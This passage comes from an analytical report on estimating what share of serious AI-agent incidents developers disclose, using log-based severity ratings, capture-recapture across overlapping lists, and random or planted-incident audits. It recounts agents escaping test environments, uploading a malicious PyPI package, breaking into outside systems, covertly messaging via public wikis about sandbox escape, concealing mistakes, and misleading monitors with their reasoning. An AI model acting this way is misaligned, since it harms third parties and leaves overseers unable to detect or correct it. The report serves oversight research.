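Victims can record only the incidents they notice, and near misses have no victims. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion. In one of the incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it in the space of about an hour, before PyPI's security systems automatically removed it. An owner of one of those systems might have recorded the package as ordinary malware, or not recorded it at all.

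Forms for reporting AI problems do not fill this gap. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. The forms ranged from seven fields on one of OpenAI's to 53 on one from MITRE, a US research organisation. Most collected only the model's name, or left further details to an open text box, so an analyst could struggle to match a victim's complaint to an entry on a developer's list.

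| Who runs the form | Required fields | All fields | What a reporter can submit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems |
| OpenAI, for reporting content | 6–9 | 12–15 | Safety incidents in OpenAI's systems |
| Google | 8–9 | 10–12 | Vulnerabilities in Google's systems |
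| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities in any system |

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive. Of the 12 forms, only Google's and the one from CERT, a centre that coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities, ask whether the reporter has made the problem public or is about to. The researchers' own form asks whether a flaw has already caused harm. It can send one report to many recipients, but it stores nothing centrally by default, so it would not create a full list of incidents.

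A victim's record is also likely to violate the exclusion restriction, because a developer has more reason to publish a breach the victim has noticed than an equally severe one the victim has missed. An investigator could avoid part of this problem by asking victims about the damage only after the developer has decided whether to publish. But the investigator would first have to find the victims, including those nobody had told about the breach.

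### An independent evaluator's private rating

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a public list that already scores each incident for overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, for instance by breaking out of a test environment. Deception covers the steps it took to conceal its actions or avoid detection. Of the listed incidents, 25 involved both, and five included active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

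These scores are less useful because the list is incomplete. METR drew the incidents from public reports such as system cards, from companies' private reports to METR, and from cheating on its own tests. METR can therefore find published incidents without the developer's help, but it learns of most hidden ones only if the developer reports them. A company willing to tell METR about an incident is probably also more willing to tell the public. The list would then over-represent disclosed incidents even if every score were accurate.

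Companies also had some control over what METR published. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participants could withdraw at any point and could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. This rule was reasonable for a risk report but would not be enough for a count in which every hidden incident matters.

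Evaluators gained more access later in the year. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still redact such data, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

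Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access" in October. It has also agreed to an independent investigation of the four break-ins, in which METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins. Such access could let an evaluator find incidents itself instead of waiting for the company to report them.

According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that companies commission independently led investigations whenever autonomous agents cause serious incidents. Such investigations would produce careful ratings, but only for incidents already known to be serious. To serve as a shadow variable, the ratings would also have to cover minor incidents and those nobody has noticed. The evaluator would also have to keep each rating confidential until the developer had decided whether to report the incident.

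### A severity rating made later from the logs

The most promising candidate is a rating made after the developer has chosen whether to report the incident. A person or a language model could make this rating months later by reading the AI agent's logs, which contain far more than public incident databases do. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes activity logs that include the prompts, the model's written reasoning, its actions and the responses of the tools it used.

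The evaluator would need to proceed in a fixed order:

1. Choose a period that has ended, and a date by which the developer had to publish.
2. Search the logs for incidents from that period, including ones the developer had not detected.
3. Remove anything that shows whether the developer published the incident, such as later correspondence or investigators' notes.
4. Give the remaining logs to a rater who does not know which incidents are public, and who answers the same questions about each.
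5. Record the severity of the published incidents separately, using one definition for all of them.

In the running example, using these ratings in place of the regulator's alarm marks would again give a reporting rate of 20%, even though 200 of the 500 high ratings belong to minor incidents and 100 serious incidents have a low rating. An analyst who treated every high rating as a serious incident would conclude that the developer had published 160 of 500, or 32%. The shadow variable method corrects for the rater's mistakes if those mistakes are equally common among disclosed and undisclosed incidents of the same severity.

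Anthropic has shown that a search on this scale is possible. After finding that its first review had missed an incident, it scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the scan. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. But it covered only one kind of incident, and Anthropic ran it with its own model. To estimate a reporting rate, an evaluator would also need to search for other kinds of incidents and include minor cases as well as the worst ones.

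Ratings from logs are also reliable only if the agent has not tampered with the logs. In METR's list, no agent took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from its transcripts or other logs. This is encouraging, although an agent that succeeded would be less likely to appear on the list.

The evaluator should also word the questions so that the rating uses only the part of the log about the outcome. Chen and colleagues separate this part from one that may affect the response decision directly and one relevant to neither. Anything that affects the decision directly belongs in X, the recorded features that the analyst adjusts for. For an AI incident, X might include whether an outside organisation had complained, while the rating would cover what the agent did to that organisation's systems.

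Chen and colleagues tested this approach on 3,300 customer-service conversations from JD.com, a Chinese retailer. Human annotators had rated every conversation, so the researchers knew the true outcomes. The researchers had language models play customers with different personalities and estimate how likely each customer was to leave a rating. They also had a language model score the conversation from the viewpoint of that customer, a typical customer or a neutral service auditor.

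The scores' average correlations with the annotators' ratings ranged from 0.29 to 0.39. Among conversations with the same rating, the chance of a response differed by less than 4.5 percentage points between scores for every prompt. When a prompt included the customer's personality, the scores tended to reflect traits that also affected whether the customer would respond. The best candidates were impersonal, factual questions, especially the yes-or-no question of whether the customer's problem had been resolved.

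By analogy, "Did the agent use another organisation's credentials?" is a better question than "How damaging would this be for the developer?" But the experiment supports the wording of the questions more strongly than it supports the exclusion restriction for AI developers, because a developer may gain a great deal from staying silent, while the simulated customers had nothing to gain.

### What could still break the log rating

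A rating made after the decision whether to report an incident cannot have influenced that decision. Among equally severe incidents, the rating and the decision can still be related if something else affected both, or if the decision affected the logs.

**Uneven logs.** A developer that plans to publish an incident has a reason to preserve and complete the incident's logs. Ordinary retention rules can have a similar effect. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, but for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. Because a developer can publish only the incidents it detects, those it could have published would tend to have fuller logs. Internal test logs may last longer, since in August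 2026 Anthropic still had transcripts from January.

In the running example, the rater gives a high rating to 75% of serious incidents and a third of minor ones. Suppose that the logs of undisclosed serious incidents are incomplete, so that the rater underestimates some of them. All other ratings stay the same, and the true reporting rate is 20% in every row:

| Undisclosed serious incidents with a high rating | Estimated number of serious incidents | Estimated reporting rate |
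|---|---|---|
| 75% | 400 | 20% |
| 60% | 285 | 28% |
| 50% | 208 | 38% |
| 40% | 131 | 61% |
| 33% | 80 | 100% |

In the last row, the undisclosed serious incidents look exactly like minor ones, so the developer appears to have published every serious incident. All of these estimates fall within the possible range, so an analyst could not detect the error from the data. A developer that knew about the method could therefore improve its apparent record by keeping poor logs of the incidents it concealed.

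A rule requiring the same logs for every run, for the same length of time, would remove most of this problem. The evaluator could also cut each log off at the end of the run so that later investigations did not make some records fuller than others. If some logs were still missing, "no log" could serve as a third rating, but only if the chance of losing a log depended on severity and X and not on whether the developer had published the incident.

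**Shared mistakes.** The same evidence may mislead both the rater and the developer. In the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its environment was a simulation, and Anthropic gave such statements too much weight in July. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the activity as causing no real harm. A later rater who trusted the model's statements could repeat the error.

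Persuasive reasoning would then make the developer less likely to notice an incident and the rater less likely to give it a high rating, which would violate the exclusion restriction. Rating the agent's actions instead of its explanations would reduce this dependence, but the rater and the developer would still be reading the same log.

**Different ideas of severity.** In July, Anthropic considered Opus 4.7's theft of data its most serious case by impact. In September, it was most concerned about Mythos 5, because of how the model had reasoned and how far it had gone to upload its package. A rater measuring damage and a developer worried about misalignment would rank these incidents differently. METR's scores for overreach and deception don't measure damage.

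Suppose that an incident counts as serious if it causes enough damage, and that half of the 400 serious incidents also involve deception by the model. The developer publishes 10% of the deceptive ones and 30% of the others, so it still publishes 80. The rater gives a high rating to 90% of the deceptive incidents and 60% of the others. The published serious incidents then include 54 with a high rating and 26 with a low one, and the equations become

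54a + 100b = 500 and
26a + 200b = 500.

Here a is about 6.1, so the estimated reporting rate is 16% rather than 20%. If the developer instead published 30% of the deceptive incidents and 10% of the others, the estimate would be 24%. These errors are smaller than those from badly uneven logs. An evaluator could avoid them by treating serious incidents with and without deception as separate severity levels, but the rating would then need at least three values.

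**The rater may not be blind.** Someone who follows AI news will recognise the PyPI incident from its log, even if the evaluator carefully removes names and dates. A language model might recognise it too, because Anthropic has published that transcript and later models may have trained on it. If the rater gives recognised incidents higher ratings, the estimate will be wrong even when the logs are complete. The evaluator could use a model that was trained before the first disclosure and has no internet access, and could compare its ratings with those of people who had not followed the case.

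### Verdicts

| Candidate | Recorded for undisclosed incidents? | Predicts severity? | Irrelevant to disclosure at equal severity? | Hidden from the public at the time? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour rate in a system card | Only for the model as a whole | Weakly | No | No | Fails |
| Measured capability | Only for the model as a whole | Unclear | Doubtful | Only for some unreleased models | Fails |
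| Usage or computing power | By the developer | Weakly | Doubtful | Usually | Too weak |
| Test environment or contractor | By the developer | Probably | No, it affects detection | Usually | Fails |
| Harm recorded by the victim | Only if the victim notices | Yes | No, the victim may go public | Not reliably | Fails |
| Evaluator's private rating | Only if the evaluator learns of the incident | Probably | Plausible if the developer does not see it | Yes | Needs a complete list |
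| Later rating from logs | Yes, where logs survive | Probably | Plausible with a blind rater and equally full logs | Yes | Most promising |

No candidate shadow variable qualifies using data that the public could obtain in late 2026. System cards and benchmark scores are public, but they are the same for every incident involving a given model. Severity labels written by AI are also public, as in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), but the OECD's monitor covers only incidents that have reached the news. Developers hold the logs and share them with evaluators under agreements.

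An evaluator could change this without releasing logs, by publishing the number of incidents at each rating and the rating of each incident the developer has already made public.

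## Incidents found by outsiders, overlapping lists and random audits

Outsiders independently found several AI incidents in 2026, and anyone can check whether the developer had already published each one. If the incidents that outsiders find were typical of all serious incidents, the share already published by the developer would be an estimate of the reporting rate. An analyst could calculate it without a register or a severity rating.

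### Who found what in 2026

| Event | Who made it public, and when | Had the developer already published it? |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, 16 July | No |
| Three break-ins during Anthropic's tests, April or later | Anthropic, 30 July | Anthropic was first |
| Unsanctioned actions in British government tests, July | UK AI Security Institute, 4 August | No |
| Agents' messages on a German wiki, May to July | Independent researchers and Reuters, 4 September | No |
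| Fourth break-in during Anthropic's tests, January | Anthropic, 9 September | Anthropic was first |
| Similar messages on at least ten more websites | Several groups of investigators, by 9 September | No |
| Six cases of misaligned behaviour | OpenAI, 16 September | OpenAI was first |
| Agents' activity on US government websites | OpenAI and the research lab Transluce, 25 September | Unclear, as both published on the same day |

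The Hugging Face breach is hard to classify because Hugging Face published it without knowing whose models were responsible. According to *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), OpenAI linked the breach to its own models on 20 July, the day before its own announcement. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) calls the hack "previously-reported" and treats only OpenAI's responsibility for it as a new disclosure. The table counts the breach as undisclosed because OpenAI's announcement came second, but an analyst who considered the attacker's identity the main disclosure could classify it differently. OpenAI later added facts in its August technical report, which also covers its agents' access to other third-party environments (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

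Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents, which involved six runs in total. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the review missed a fourth incident because the company wanted to publish quickly and relied on an AI agent's search, which overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff noticed these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, so the prospect of an outside investigation helped uncover the incident before the investigation began.

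The UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them in 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in 35. According to Anthropic, the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and published its findings on 4 August, a week after the tests. Neither developer had much chance to publish first, so although these actions count as undisclosed, they aren't evidence that either company was reluctant to disclose them.

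The German wiki is stronger evidence of reluctance. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) dates the agents' first posts there to 24 May. A moderator noticed them on 2 June and began deleting them as spam, without knowing where they came from. SiliconANGLE reports that visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared on 21 June and that the agents' editing stopped the next day. The researchers concluded that OpenAI employees had probably found the messages and shut the agents down. If so, OpenAI knew about the incident for almost eleven weeks before the researchers published it. During that time, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of any cases similar to the Hugging Face breach, and Nolan reports that it refused to answer. OpenAI's explanation was that it had treated misalignment mainly as a research question to discuss in publications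 such as system cards.

Within days, other investigators had found more websites. Satter and Seetharaman reviewed the findings of six individuals or groups for Reuters in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. One had found at least 10 sites, another 18 and a third 23. OpenAI said its own review had found nothing that matched the Hugging Face breach in severity or scale.

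On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used two US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. The same day, Transluce reported a failed attempt to hack a Department of Education website. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, report that Transluce had also told OpenAI about new details it had found about the agents' activity on government sites. OpenAI attributed its disclosure to its own continuing review, so it is unclear how much Transluce's work contributed.

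A day later, Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes, many of them not yet public. The episodes varied in severity and included failed attempts to get around safeguards. Some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most had caused no known harm in the real world.

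### Estimating a total from two overlapping lists

Ecologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then make a second catch. If a third of the fish in the second catch are marked, the marked fish are probably about a third of all the fish in the lake.

For AI incidents, the developer's disclosures can serve as the marks and the outsiders' discoveries as the second catch. Suppose a developer has disclosed 20 serious incidents, outsiders have found 12, and 4 are on both lists. These numbers are invented. The developer disclosed 4 of the outsiders' 12 incidents, so the estimated reporting rate is 4/12, or 33%. If its 20 disclosures are a third of all serious incidents, the total is

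20 × 12 / 4 = 60.

The two lists together contain 28 different incidents, which leaves an estimated 32 that nobody has revealed:

| | Found by outsiders | Not found by outsiders | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed by the developer | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Not disclosed | 8 | 32 (estimated) | 40 |
| All | 12 | 48 | 60 |

The rate is imprecise even if every assumption holds, because it is based on only 12 incidents. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 61%.

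The method assumes that the two lists are independent. Write O = 1 if outsiders find an incident and O = 0 if they do not. The assumption is then

P(R = 1 | O = 1, Y = 1) = P(R = 1 | O = 0, Y = 1),

which means that the developer is equally likely to disclose a serious incident whether or not outsiders find it. This is an exclusion restriction of the same form as the one for a shadow variable, with discovery in place of Z. It replaces the full list, since the analyst needs no information about the incidents that nobody revealed. But the two lists cannot refute it, because any number in the "neither" cell fits the other three.

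An analyst can still calculate how much a violation of independence would matter. The odds ratio in the table below compares the odds of disclosure for incidents that outsiders find with the odds for those they miss. It equals 1 if the lists are independent.

| Odds ratio | Incidents on neither list | Total | Reporting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 28 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 44 | 45% |
| 1 | 32 | 60 | 33% |
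| 2 | 64 | 92 | 22% |
| 5 | 160 | 188 | 11% |

The upper limit of 71% does not depend on independence. The developer failed to disclose 8 of the 28 incidents on the two lists, so its reporting rate cannot exceed 20/28. This is the same as the cohort argument, which also gives no lower limit.

### How the lists come to depend on each other

When outsiders discover an incident, the developer often discloses it in response. Suppose that of the 4 incidents on both lists, the developer published 1 before outsiders found it and 3 afterwards. Only disclosures made before discovery can count, so the reporting rate is 1/12, or 8%, instead of 33%. The developer's list shrinks to 17 incidents, and the estimated total rises to 17 × 12 / 1 = 204. An analyst therefore needs the date of each disclosure and each discovery. These dates may not be enough if an outsider contacts the developer privately before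 either of them publishes, as Transluce did.

Outsiders' lists can also depend on developers' reporting, when outsiders compile them from what developers publish. METR took 24 entries in its list of agent incidents from public sources, and 21 of those came from Anthropic's system cards. If an analyst treated these 21 as incidents found by outsiders, Anthropic's estimated reporting rate would be 100%, because Anthropic had reported all of them.

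Investigative reporting has the opposite bias. It makes a developer look more secretive than it is, because journalists and researchers generally have little reason to rediscover a published incident. For example, the investigators in the Reuters article counted "previously undisclosed" websites, which excluded any site that OpenAI had already named. The overlap with OpenAI's own disclosures would therefore be zero no matter how many sites it had named.

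Comparing outsiders' lists with each other does not solve the problem, because many investigators searched for the same kinds of traces, such as text or usernames that agents had left on the German wiki. One of them gave the first report's data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same traces, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). If two groups had found 18 and 23 sites with 15 in common, capture–recapture would estimate a total of about 28, which would suggest that they had found nearly everything. But both groups would have missed agents that left different traces. Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who discovered the wiki messages, told Reuters that "we have no idea how much is out there."

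Conspicuous incidents create dependence even when nobody copies or reacts to anyone else. An incident that disrupts a well-known service is easier for outsiders to find and harder for the developer to ignore. In the next table, the two lists are independent among conspicuous incidents and also among obscure ones:

| | Conspicuous | Obscure | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | 12 | 84 | 96 |
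| Disclosed by the developer | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Found by outsiders | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| On both lists | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Reporting rate | 50% | 17% | 21% |

The totals of 20, 12 and 4 are the same as before, so an analyst who ignored the distinction would again estimate 60 incidents and a rate of 33%. The true figures are 96 and 21%. Separate calculations for the two groups give the right answer here, but the estimate for obscure incidents depends on a single overlap. With two overlaps, it would fall from 84 to 42.

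Outsiders cannot find some incidents. In one of the six cases that OpenAI published in September, agents exchanged messages through a software repository inside the company, where no volunteer searching the web could have found them. Outsiders' discoveries can at best yield a reporting rate for incidents that leave traces outside the company, and a developer may treat those incidents differently because it knows somebody might find them.

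### Does the record of 2026 support an estimate?

The record does not support a numerical estimate of any developer's reporting rate, partly because researchers have not agreed on what counts as one incident. Lemieux and Abouzeid define an incident as one documented departure from a rule by one agent or one coordinated set of agents. Under that definition, the Hugging Face breach is one incident, although *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part. The German wiki could be counted as one incident, as more than 15,000 (one per edit), or as 3,700 (one per agent name, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*).

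How strong the evidence appears depends heavily on what counts as one incident. If an analyst counts the Hugging Face breach and the wiki messages as OpenAI's two serious incidents that outsiders revealed first, the estimated rate is 0/2, or 0%, because OpenAI had published neither. But even a developer that published 78% of its serious incidents would publish neither of two such incidents about 5% of the time. If the analyst adds the 23 further websites as separate incidents, the estimate becomes 0/25, and the highest publication rate that would produce this result at least 5% of the time falls to 11%. The additional sites do not justify this precision, because the same agents probably used most of them and OpenAI may have made a single decision to say nothing about any of them.

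The tens of thousands of episodes under investigation are no more useful as a denominator, because the reporting rate depends on how many of them were serious. Suppose there were 20,000 episodes and a developer had published 10 serious incidents. If one episode in 1,000 was serious, there would be 20 serious incidents and the reporting rate would be 50%. If one in 100 was serious, there would be 200 and the rate would be 5%. Frequencies from tests can also mislead. Mills reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of certain runs, but Anthropic had designed those tasks so that the model could not complete them without escaping.

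Lemieux and Abouzeid, who coded 18 incidents from 2026, say their collection cannot show how common such behaviour is, because it includes only incidents that somebody observed and disclosed. They also quote OpenAI's warning that its reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs". Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI described its earlier disclosures as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

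OpenAI did not publish the wiki incident before outsiders did, so its reporting rate for incidents of that kind was below 100% in the summer of 2026.

### Matching incidents with company records

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched AI incidents with company records on a much larger scale, using 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies. US securities law requires these companies to tell investors about material risks. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had made suitable filings both before and after the event.

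The researchers used two language models to classify incidents and filings into 24 types of risk, and a human coder's labels for 100 incidents agreed closely with the main model's. They counted a harmful event or continuing episode, together with any later lawsuits or investigations, as one incident. For half of the 1,901 incidents, the company mentioned the relevant type of risk or reported the incident in its next filings. But companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases, or 1.7%.

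The 50% and 1.7% figures differ so much because they count different things as disclosure. A company can warn investors that AI systems may produce false information without disclosing that one has done so. Such general warnings have become more common. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But after an incident of a type it had already mentioned, a company usually left the relevant passage unchanged or revised it only in general terms.

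The 1.7% is not a reporting rate for AI incidents either. A company may describe an incident on its website without mentioning it in a filing. The study also covers only incidents that had already become public, and it leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, Google's parent.

One could treat the databases as the list of incidents found by outsiders and the filings as the company's list. The share for hidden incidents is probably even lower than 1.7%. The two shares would be equal if publicity had no effect on what companies file, but publicity can lead to lawsuits and questions from investors, which give a company more reason to mention an incident.

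The study of cyberattacks by Amir, Levi and Livne found that share prices fell more after attacks that companies had withheld. It separated attacks that companies disclosed immediately from those that outsiders exposed. No attack can belong to both groups, because outsiders cannot expose what a company has already announced. Without an overlap, capture–recapture cannot estimate how many attacks remained hidden.

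AI incidents present the same difficulty unless outsiders have records made before the disclosure. Transluce found traces of agents' activity in urlquery.net's archived records, which existed regardless of what OpenAI published. If researchers searched such an archive for all serious incidents before looking at developers' disclosures, they could find both published and unpublished cases and measure the overlap with those disclosures.

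### Contractors' and regulators' records

Contractors may hold better records than the public web. Irregular, the contractor in Anthropic's incidents, could keep its own list of them. But Anthropic told Irregular about the first three on 27 July, so any list Irregular compiled afterwards would partly copy Anthropic's. Its raw logs would be more useful if somebody searched them separately. Cloud companies also have relevant records, since investigators traced some of the wiki agents' activity to Microsoft infrastructure that OpenAI sometimes uses.

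A regulator's list depends on the developer more directly, because it consists largely of incidents that developers chose or were obliged to report. If a developer reports an incident confidentially and publishes it for the same reasons, the overlap will be too large and the estimated reporting rate too high. If it reports to the regulator instead of the public, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too low. The comparison is still useful because it gives the share of confidentially reported incidents that the developer also published.

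With three lists, such as records from a developer, a contractor and independent researchers, an analyst can allow for dependence between each pair. But the estimated number of incidents missing from all three still depends on an assumption about how the three lists interact.

### Replacing the assumption with a random draw

In a random audit, an outside auditor draws test runs or user sessions at random from the developer's complete logs, looks for serious incidents among them, and checks which of those incidents the developer had published before the draw. The developer's choices cannot affect what the auditor draws, so the exclusion restriction holds by design.

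Suppose the auditor finds 50 serious incidents and the true reporting rate is 20%. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50) ≈ 0.11,

or about 11 percentage points. An auditor who found that the developer had published 10 of the 50 would therefore put the rate between roughly 9% and 31%. With 200 incidents, the margin would be half as large. The auditor could also check which of the 50 the developer had detected, and so separate failures of detection from decisions not to publish.

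Finding 50 serious incidents through random audits is difficult. Anthropic's first review found six incident runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that frequency, 10,000 runs drawn at random would contain 0.4 incident runs on average, and about two-thirds of such audits would find none. An auditor would need about 1.2 million runs to find 50, more than eight times as many as Anthropic reviewed.

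Auditors must therefore oversample the runs most likely to contain incidents. In the British tests, about 8% of runs that were deliberately given internet access and lacked the developers' usual cybersecurity safeguards contained unsanctioned actions. The definition was broader than Anthropic's, but at that frequency about 610 runs would be enough to find 50 with such actions. Auditors can draw these high-risk runs more often than others, as long as every run has a known chance of selection above zero. They then weight each incident by one divided by its run's chance of selection.

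In an invented example, a developer has logs of one million runs, and an automated filter flags 10,000 of them as risky. The auditor reads half of the flagged runs and 1% of the rest:

| | Flagged runs | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in the logs | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Runs the auditor reads | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Serious incidents found | 40 | 1 |
| Of these, published by the developer | 12 | 0 |
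| Weight of each incident | 2 | 100 |
| Estimated serious incidents | 80 | 100 |
| Estimated published incidents | 24 | 0 |

The estimated reporting rate is 24/180, or 13%. Without the weights, it would be 12/41, or 29%, because the auditor deliberately looked where incidents were easiest to find. The estimate also depends heavily on the one incident found among the unflagged runs. If the auditor had missed it, the result would have been 24/80, or 30%. Yet finding none in 9,900 runs would still be compatible with up to about 300 incidents among the 990,000, and so with a reporting rate as low as 6%. Reading more flagged runs would not reduce this uncertainty. The auditor would need a better filter or a larger sample of unflagged runs.

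Anthropic's wider search had a similar first stage. A random sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts that this stage did not flag would help show how much it missed. OpenAI has already monitored part of its training in a comparable way. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe a monitor, applied to 20% of samples, that six weeks later caught GPT-5.6 Sol's instructions to conceal mistakes. If those samples were a random fifth, each case the monitor caught would represent about five cases across all samples.

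An incident can also extend over several runs. Four of Anthropic's six incident runs attacked the same organisation and formed one incident. In a random 10% sample of runs, that incident would have a 34% chance of appearing, compared with 10% for a single-run incident. Incidents that involve many runs may be harder to keep secret. If so, an auditor who gave every sampled incident the same weight would overestimate the reporting rate.

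A valid audit requires the auditor, not the developer, to draw the sample from a complete index of runs. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach was not designed as such an audit. OpenAI set its scope, which excluded earlier training incidents and a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI also supplied about 1,300 transcripts to Wijk and colleagues, who worked on its premises for six days in total. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI provided a more complete set, but some of the agents' activity was still missing.

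Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but they also acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of their editorial decisions. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the companies they investigate for continued access. The access that Anthropic gave METR in October (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*) could make a random draw feasible. Fixing the sample size and publication terms in advance would leave the company less room to influence the result.

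### Planted incidents

Instead of waiting for serious incidents, which are rare, auditors can insert records of simulated ones into the developer's logs and count how many its monitors and staff detect. If they detect 30 of 40, the developer's detection rate for incidents of that kind is about 75%.

Planted incidents measure only detection, because staff who investigate one will probably discover that it is artificial, and the developer then has nothing to publish. The reporting rate cannot exceed the detection rate, so the result still gives an upper bound. To estimate the reporting rate, the auditor would also need an honest internal record of detected incidents to calculate what share the developer had published.

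The planted incidents must be as hard to notice as real ones. Anthropic ran a similar test when it tried its newer safeguards on its three main incidents. Its live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the safeguard for autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two of the three. But Anthropic already knew about these incidents. An auditor who planted only familiar failures would overestimate how many unfamiliar ones the developer detects, and would therefore set the upper limit on its reporting rate too high.

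## What a weak or slightly invalid variable can still show

Until somebody carries out a random audit, analysts will have to work with imperfect variables, such as severity ratings made from logs. A rating may predict severity only weakly, have too few values to separate all the levels of severity that matter, or be slightly related to disclosure even among equally severe incidents. A larger sample can compensate only for the weak prediction. If the rating has either of the other problems, the analyst has to report a range for the reporting rate.

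### Faint relevance

Bücker measures relevance on a scale from 0 to 1, as the correlation between Z and the part of the outcome that recorded features do not explain. In simulations with a continuous outcome, Bücker estimated how strongly the chance of a response depended on that outcome and computed two kinds of 95% interval. The first is the usual one, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The second contains every strength of dependence that a test does not reject, so it is unbounded if the data cannot rule out even extreme values.

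| Relevance | Bounded sets, 500 observations | Bounded sets, 8,000 observations | Ordinary intervals containing the truth, 8,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52.7% | 88.5% | 93.2% |
| 0.2 | 15.5% | 58.5% | 94.6% |
| 0.05 | 1.8% | 6.8% | 90.5% |

The sets based on testing contained the true value about 95% of the time at every level of relevance. The ordinary intervals clearly fell short of 95% only at a relevance of 0.05, since their 93.2% coverage at another level is within the sampling error of 400 simulated runs. At a relevance of 0.05, more than 90% of the sets based on testing were unbounded, even with 8,000 observations.

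Dufour (1997), in *Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics With Applications to Structural and Dynamic Models*, proved that valid sets must behave this way. Suppose the alarm marks in the running example had no relation to severity. Every reporting rate from 11.4% to 100% would then make the same data equally likely. A valid procedure must include the true rate in at least 95% of samples, whatever that rate is. Since the samples have the same distribution at every rate, the procedure must include 11.4% in at least 95% of them and 100% in at least 95%. It must therefore include both in at least 90%, and an interval that includes both covers the whole range. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) derives the same figure for a share that an analyst tries to estimate from an uninformative signal.

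The same reasoning applies to arbitrarily large values because the strength of dependence has no upper limit, so a valid set must be unbounded at least 95% of the time. If the marks are only very slightly related to severity, the data look almost the same as if they were unrelated, and the probabilities are almost as high. Bücker credits Nakano and Hoshino (2026) with showing this for shadow variables, where their valid sets for an average became unbounded as relevance vanished.

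An ordinary interval is always bounded, so it can't meet this requirement. It fails when the estimate involves dividing by a number close to zero. A blog post, *You can't construct confidence intervals near a region of non-identifiability* (2022), simulates the ratio of two estimates when the true denominator is small compared with its error. The nominal 95% interval usually contained the true ratio in fewer than 400 of 1,000 runs. Solving the equations for the running example also requires dividing by a number that approaches zero as the marks lose their relation to severity.

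### A few dozen incidents

Even a fairly good mark can be too weak if there are few incidents. Suppose the register held 50 incidents instead of 1,000, in the same proportions:

| | High alarm | Low alarm | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious, disclosed | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Minor, disclosed | 5 | 10 | 15 |
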